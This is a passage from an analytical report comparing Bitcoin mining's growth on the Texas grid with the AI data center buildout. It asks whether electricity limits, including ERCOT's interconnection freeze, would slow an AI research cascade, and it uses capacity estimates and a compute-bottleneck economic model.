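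Consumer and environmental campaigners thought the freeze was too weak. Public Citizen's Kathryn Guerra called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign for issuing permits before the public had seen the community review. Sam Law of FracTracker called the episode "political theatre" and asked for a true moratorium.

Texas may get a moratorium on new data-center permits. Hinojosa, who wants one, won on 3 November and takes office on 19 January 2027. She objects that data centers use up water and electricity while residents have no say, and she wants protections for household bills and more power for local governments. It is unclear how far her moratorium would reach. She has said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*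 cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that about 25 GW of projects are under construction in Texas and another 4.6 GW have permits. A ban on new permits would not affect those projects but would stop some 90 GW at earlier stages. The legislative session runs until May 2027, and a bill already backed by most of the state senate would take effect that September, so a pause that lasts until new laws are in place could last most of a year.

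### What early mines left for later entrants

Mining shaped the Texas rules most clearly at the start. The 75 MW threshold that ERCOT set in 2022 was reused in the 2023 law, Senate Bill 6, Batch Zero and the freeze. Senate Bill 6 also ordered the PUC to re-examine the 4CP transmission charge that miners had avoided. But mines made up less than a tenth of the queue by the end of 2025, and data center requests overwhelmed the old studies. AI developers would probably have faced something like Batch Zero even if no miners had come to Texas.

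The mines do restrict newcomers directly in one way. Mines without ride-through capability count toward the 3,200 MW limit, but ERCOT takes any necessary cuts from the projects under study. If existing and base-load sites in an area could already lose 3,000 MW in one fault, newcomers there could add only 200 MW unless they paid for equipment that stays connected during a fault.

Newcomers also wait longer. Whinstone had its first machines running at Rockdale about a year after it announced the project. Developers of the 373 excluded projects cannot apply for the next group study until summer 2027. If that study follows Batch Zero's original timetable, they will learn their allocations in spring 2028 and see a final transmission plan that fall, with construction of the lines to follow. The audit's delay could push both dates back.

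Owners of running mines avoid most of this for their existing load. Core Scientific should be able to convert its 300 MW mine at Pecos during the pause, but any grid power for its planned expansion there needs new approval.

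## What the record implies for an AI research cascade

The Texas freeze holds back newcomers much more than owners of connected sites, which is a problem for the precedent argument. According to that argument, miners obtained gigawatts quickly because of features that AI sites share or could acquire, so limited grid capacity need not stop an AI research cascade. AI companies have now built enough data centers to test directly whether miners were quick.

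### Mining's pace and AI's pace

Load at large Texas sites, most of them mines in the early years, grew by 0.65 to 0.8 GW a year between 2024 and 2026. Mining grew fastest after China's ban, when miners added up to 3.7 GW outside China in eight months, a rate of up to about 5.5 GW a year. That growth was spread over several countries and many existing connections.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, also called critical IT load. The largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle, an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, the xAI (now SpaceXAI) site in Memphis that had been the largest in September, had 946 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW.

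These three sites alone have probably grown faster than all the large loads in Texas did. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 systems, reports that the leading one in March 2025, the original Colossus, needed about 300 MW. If none of the three sites was larger than that at the time, together they added at least 1.9 GW in 20 months, or 1.1 GW a year. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If its estimates for all three sites were too high by that factor, the sites would still have added about 0.66 GW a year, the low end of the Texas range.

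Abilene shows how fast one site can grow. It had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, and then added roughly 500 MW in under seven months. But ERCOT's monthly readings for large loads rose by only about 250 MW between October 2025 and July 2026. Abilene may have grown mostly after July, drawn less than its capacity, or used power that ERCOT does not meter. Mine closures may also have offset some of its load.

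Lawson and colleagues note that nobody publishes comprehensive figures for data center electricity use, so worldwide totals for AI are estimates. Epoch AI put global AI power capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, and a rough check supports that figure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, chipmakers had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by then. At 1.4 kilowatts of site power each, those would draw 21 GW, and older chips need more power for the same computing. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If AI capacity did the same, developers added about 15 GW in 2025, slightly more than the Bitcoin network drew in early 2023.

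| Load | Period | Pace | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites in Texas | May 2024 to July 2026 | 0.65 to 0.8 GW a year | Peak demand, partly estimated |
| Large sites in Texas, by each site's all-time record | May 2024 to April 2026 | 1.6 GW a year | Sum of records, including closed mines |
| Mining outside China | May 2021 to January 2022 | Up to 5.5 GW a year | Estimate from hashrate |
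| Three largest AI sites | March 2025 to November 2026 | At least 1.1 GW a year | Estimated IT power |
| All AI data centers worldwide | 2025 | About 15 GW a year | Estimated capacity |

Estimates for the United States alone conflict. Huq (2025) reported that EPRI, working with Epoch AI, put US AI demand at about 5 GW in August 2025. But Pilz and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the computing in their dataset was in the United States, and applying that share to the worldwide capacity would give more than 20 GW. Data centers draw less than their capacity, but that probably cannot explain a fourfold gap. Even the low estimate is close to the 5.2 GW that US miners drew on average in 2023.

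Delays are common in the AI buildout too. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), a commentary from the NYU research institute DRI, claims that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. It attributes this to a shortage of electrical equipment, with transformer waits now at four to five years. If the rest opens on time, the country will still add about 6 GW in one year, seven to nine times the Texas pace.

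The first claim in the precedent argument is therefore true but no longer very useful, because AI developers have obtained more gigawatts of power than miners did, so their own record is better evidence of what they can do.

### How much spare capacity is left

Miners expanded fastest where they could use grid capacity that someone else had left behind, as at Rockdale's closed smelter and the American hosting sites that took in Chinese machines in 2021. Kazakhstan had little spare capacity and ran short of electricity within months. Nobody expanded a grid quickly to serve miners in any of these cases.

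In Texas, developers have since claimed the spare capacity many times over but have not used it. About 5 GW of approved load sat idle in July 2026, and ERCOT has conditionally promised to plan for 66.4 GW of base load in Batch Zero. The Duke University study found room in ERCOT for 6.5 to 14.7 GW of new load that accepts occasional cuts. The 66.4 GW is 4.5 to 10 times that amount, so serving all of it would require new power plants and lines.

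Spare energy is still plentiful at most hours. On 1 April 2026, wind and solar plants supplied the entire Texas grid while 17 GW of reserves were available, according to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026). Firm capacity, meaning power a site can rely on at all hours, is scarce. Batch Zero projects will get their first firm power in 2028 at the earliest, and many will not reach their full load until 2033.

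CSIS warns that a project might be unable to open if the developer's share of power is less than one building needs. Bitcoin mines faced this problem less because an owner could install a few containers of machines and add more later.

Some writers overstate how easily the remaining capacity can be used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out to Power the AI Revolution* cites the Duke study as evidence that the United States could connect about 100 GW with no new power supply or delivery infrastructure. The study did not model transmission, so it cannot support the claim about delivery. Utilities outside Texas are already running into local limits. For example, NYU DRI reports that AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers.

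The second step of the precedent argument is therefore only partly right. Miners' mobility and simple buildings helped most where grid connections already existed, and latecomers cannot count on finding those.

### Flexibility and freedom of location

AI companies can probably acquire the kind of flexibility that helps a site connect. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* reports that data centers in the lowest reliability class promise 99.671% uptime. That allows about 29 hours of downtime a year, more than the 22 hours required in the Duke study's mildest case. Goldman Sachs argues that AI operators value speed and scale more than perfect uptime. But the 29 hours would have to cover a site's own equipment failures as well as the grid's cuts, and customers who expect 99.999% uptime accept only about five minutes of downtime a year.

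Miners' other kind of flexibility, switching off whenever power is expensive, will probably remain rare at AI sites because operators lose far more income from an idle AI computer than from an idle mining machine.

AI companies also have fewer possible sites than Bitcoin miners. Nearly a third of Core Scientific's contracted power was too far from cities and fiber lines for AI use. Miners could ship machines to Kazakhstan within weeks, but US export controls limit where companies can send advanced AI chips, as Pilz and colleagues describe. A federal advisory board warned that some companies were nevertheless considering sites abroad because of slow US power timelines, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

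Developers can partly make up for this by dividing the work among several sites. Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly trained across more than one AI supercomputer. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Each of the dozen sites would need about 830 MW, more than Riot's entire mine at Rockdale. Dividing a training run therefore lets a company draw on several grids, but the company still could not rely on 50 MW pockets of spare capacity as miners could.

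In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to let data centers locate beside power plants, potentially without waiting for new transmission lines (Latitude Media, *The great electron race*), but Texas restricted such arrangements in Senate Bill 6. Developers can also build their own generators, but Lawson and colleagues report that only about 2 GW of on-site power, 2.2% of the amount announced, was operating by mid-2026.

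### Doubling a one-gigawatt site

Even if AI companies could copy everything miners did, they would need much more power than miners did. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. They extrapolated that the largest system would need 1 GW in June 2027 and 9 GW in June 2030. New Carlisle passed 1 GW by November 2026, ahead of that schedule. According to Epoch AI, the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

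The table starts with a site that has 1 GW in November 2026 and shows its size one, two and three years later. The power added during each year is in parentheses.

| November | Doubling every year | Doubling every ten months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 GW (+1) | 2.3 GW (+1.3) | 8 GW (+7) |
| 2028 | 4 GW (+2) | 5.3 GW (+3.0) | 64 GW (+56) |
| 2029 | 8 GW (+4) | 12.1 GW (+6.8) | 512 GW (+448) |

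If the site doubles every year, it needs 7 GW more over three years. At 0.65 to 0.8 GW a year, all the large sites in Texas together would add only 2.0 to 2.4 GW in that time. They would take five to six years to add the 4 GW that the site needs in the third year alone. After about 3.4 doublings, by early 2030, the site would match all 10.275 GW of mining capacity that EIA found in the United States.

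A cascade that needed new hardware for every step could require much faster growth. If the site's power draw doubled every four months, it would match all of EIA's mines after about 13 months. After two years it would draw 64 GW, more than half of US industry's average draw in 2025 (120 GW, by Ostrovsky's figure). After three years it would need more than the country's average draw of about 470 GW. More efficient chips would slow this growth only slightly. Computing per watt rose by 1.34 times a year in Pilz and colleagues' data, so a year's eightfold increase in computing would still need about six times the power. No grid could supply that for long, so the cascade would have to slow down within about two years.

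These sums omit several things, some of which make the task harder. The site's 1 GW is IT power, while EIA's figure is power at the grid connection. To estimate a site's total power, Epoch AI usually multiplies its IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google, and by 1.4 for others. Converted mines have grid connections about 1.5 times as large as their IT load. The 7 GW of added IT power would therefore need 8.4 to 10.5 GW of supply. After the same correction, the mines could power only about 6.9 GW of AI computers, enough for 2.8 doublings.

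One site is also a small part of the demand. Doubling the world's AI capacity from its level at the end of 2025 would have taken another 30 GW in the first year. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if trends continue. Homes, factories and rival AI companies would want power from the same grids.

Other omitted factors make the task easier. Texas is only one grid, and miners' revenue limited how fast mining grew there, so the grid may have been able to handle faster growth. AI developers are also building in many places. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's data are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, and would have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power by 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of that year.

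That plan falls short of yearly doubling, which would require nearly 3 GW at one site by then. Going from New Carlisle's current size to Fairwater's planned size would mean doubling about every 16 months. But Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer who breaks ground soon could still build a larger site than Fairwater.

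A cascade also does not depend on one site. In the economic model described earlier, C is all the compute a developer devotes to research. Ostrovsky cites estimates that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, with the rest going to experiments and abandoned models. That other work can run in many places. A developer that used a quarter of its chips for research could quadruple C, equal to two doublings, by moving all its other chips to research. This would need no new electricity, but the company would give up its revenue from customers.

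### Whether electricity will hold AI back

Ostrovsky thinks US electricity supply will probably keep up with data centers. American generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, and the flat real price of electricity suggests that nobody needed more. Ostrovsky expects suppliers to respond to new demand with gas turbines, solar plants and batteries. Electricity is also cheap compared with chips. At Riot's price of $40 per MWh, it adds about 4% to the $1,000 per MWh that an H100 cluster must earn to recover its cost. Ho, Edelman, You and Denain took a similar view in their December 2025 newsletter.

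Mining evidence supports part of this view. Riot and its rivals paid for substations, and AI companies now pay high rents for mining sites, so customers will spend money to get connected. But in none of the mining cases did several gigawatts of new load quickly lead to new power plants. Kazakhstan's planned plants were years away. Texas miners used existing plants, and the new ones now in the queue face financing trouble. CSIS counts about 60 GW of gas plants waiting for connections in Texas, and roughly 5 GW of proposed gas capacity without viable financing.

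CSIS and Works in Progress think electricity already holds AI back. Ostrovsky agrees that grid connections have been a bottleneck and that AI companies turned to gas turbines to get around it. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a country can build enough power plants over a decade and still leave a developer waiting three years for a substation.

Newcomers are limited by the wait for a grid connection, while owners who already have one are limited by how fast they can put up buildings. Core Scientific has faced both limits. Its Hunt County site is waiting for a connection. Its Denton site already had one, and only the buildings were late.

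Pilz and colleagues predict that power will become the main constraint on the largest AI supercomputers. They consider a 2 GW system in 2028 feasible, but expect severe permitting and equipment problems at 9 GW. They propose that developers split training across sites, so their prediction is more about limits on a single campus than limits on AI progress. Riot has announced no more than 1 GW at Corsicana, so mining offers no evidence about 9 GW sites.

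### A cascade driven by better software

A cascade might also need very little new power. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software from loops in which AI also designs better chips or builds more of them. The software loop could in principle run entirely on existing machines.

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection using a standard economic formula for output from two inputs:

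Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is the labor of AI researchers. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is negative, the two are complements, and even unlimited researchers cannot raise the speed above a ceiling:

maximum Y = K · α^(1/ρ)

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets α at 0.5, meaning that today a 1% increase in either compute or labor speeds up progress by 0.5%.

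| ρ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI argued from a study of US factories that ρ might be about −0.4, in which case a software-driven acceleration would end before it made AI even ten times more efficient. Forethought objects that the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two in such studies, while a cascade would change it by many orders of magnitude. The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but a cascade would produce smarter and faster ones. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a developer can run more experiments on the same machines.

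A skeptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better software does not increase their number. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. The reply is reasonable, although progress might have been faster with more large experiments. Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, a range based on judgment in what it calls a rough research note.

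The ceilings are also very sensitive to α, which nobody has measured well. With ρ at −0.2, an α of 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 times to about 6 times, and an α of 0.3 raises it to about 400 times. Compute has grown much faster than research staff at AI companies, so there is little reason to expect the two to matter equally today. If people are now the scarcer input, α is below 0.5 and automated researchers would help more than the table shows.

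The formula's ceiling is proportional to K, so a developer that doubles its compute doubles the highest speed it can reach. If the ceiling is 6 times today's speed, a cascade would soon be limited by new chips, and therefore by the power to run them. If it is 1,000 times, the grid would matter little until very late. Bitcoin mining offers no evidence about which case is right, because miners make more guesses by using more power, and clever labor cannot replace those guesses.

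Mining gives a reason to doubt that better software would reduce the demand for power, since miners used much of each efficiency gain to make more guesses. Ostrovsky finds that AI developers have likewise used efficiency gains to build larger models and serve more customers. A software cascade could begin while every developer was trying to buy more power, even if the cascade itself needed little.

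For a fast cascade, the construction times in the mining cases matter more than the size of the loads. Even Denton, which already had a connection, took 20 months to finish. A developer that committed to a new site on the first day of a one-year cascade would get little or no power there before the cascade ended. Such a cascade would run on compute already installed. In the model described earlier, with λ at 0.5, a developer that started with twice as much compute would do research about 1.4 times as fast. A five-year cascade would leave time for new sites to open, but developers in Texas who still need a firm connection would depend on allocations that begin in 2028 at the earliest.
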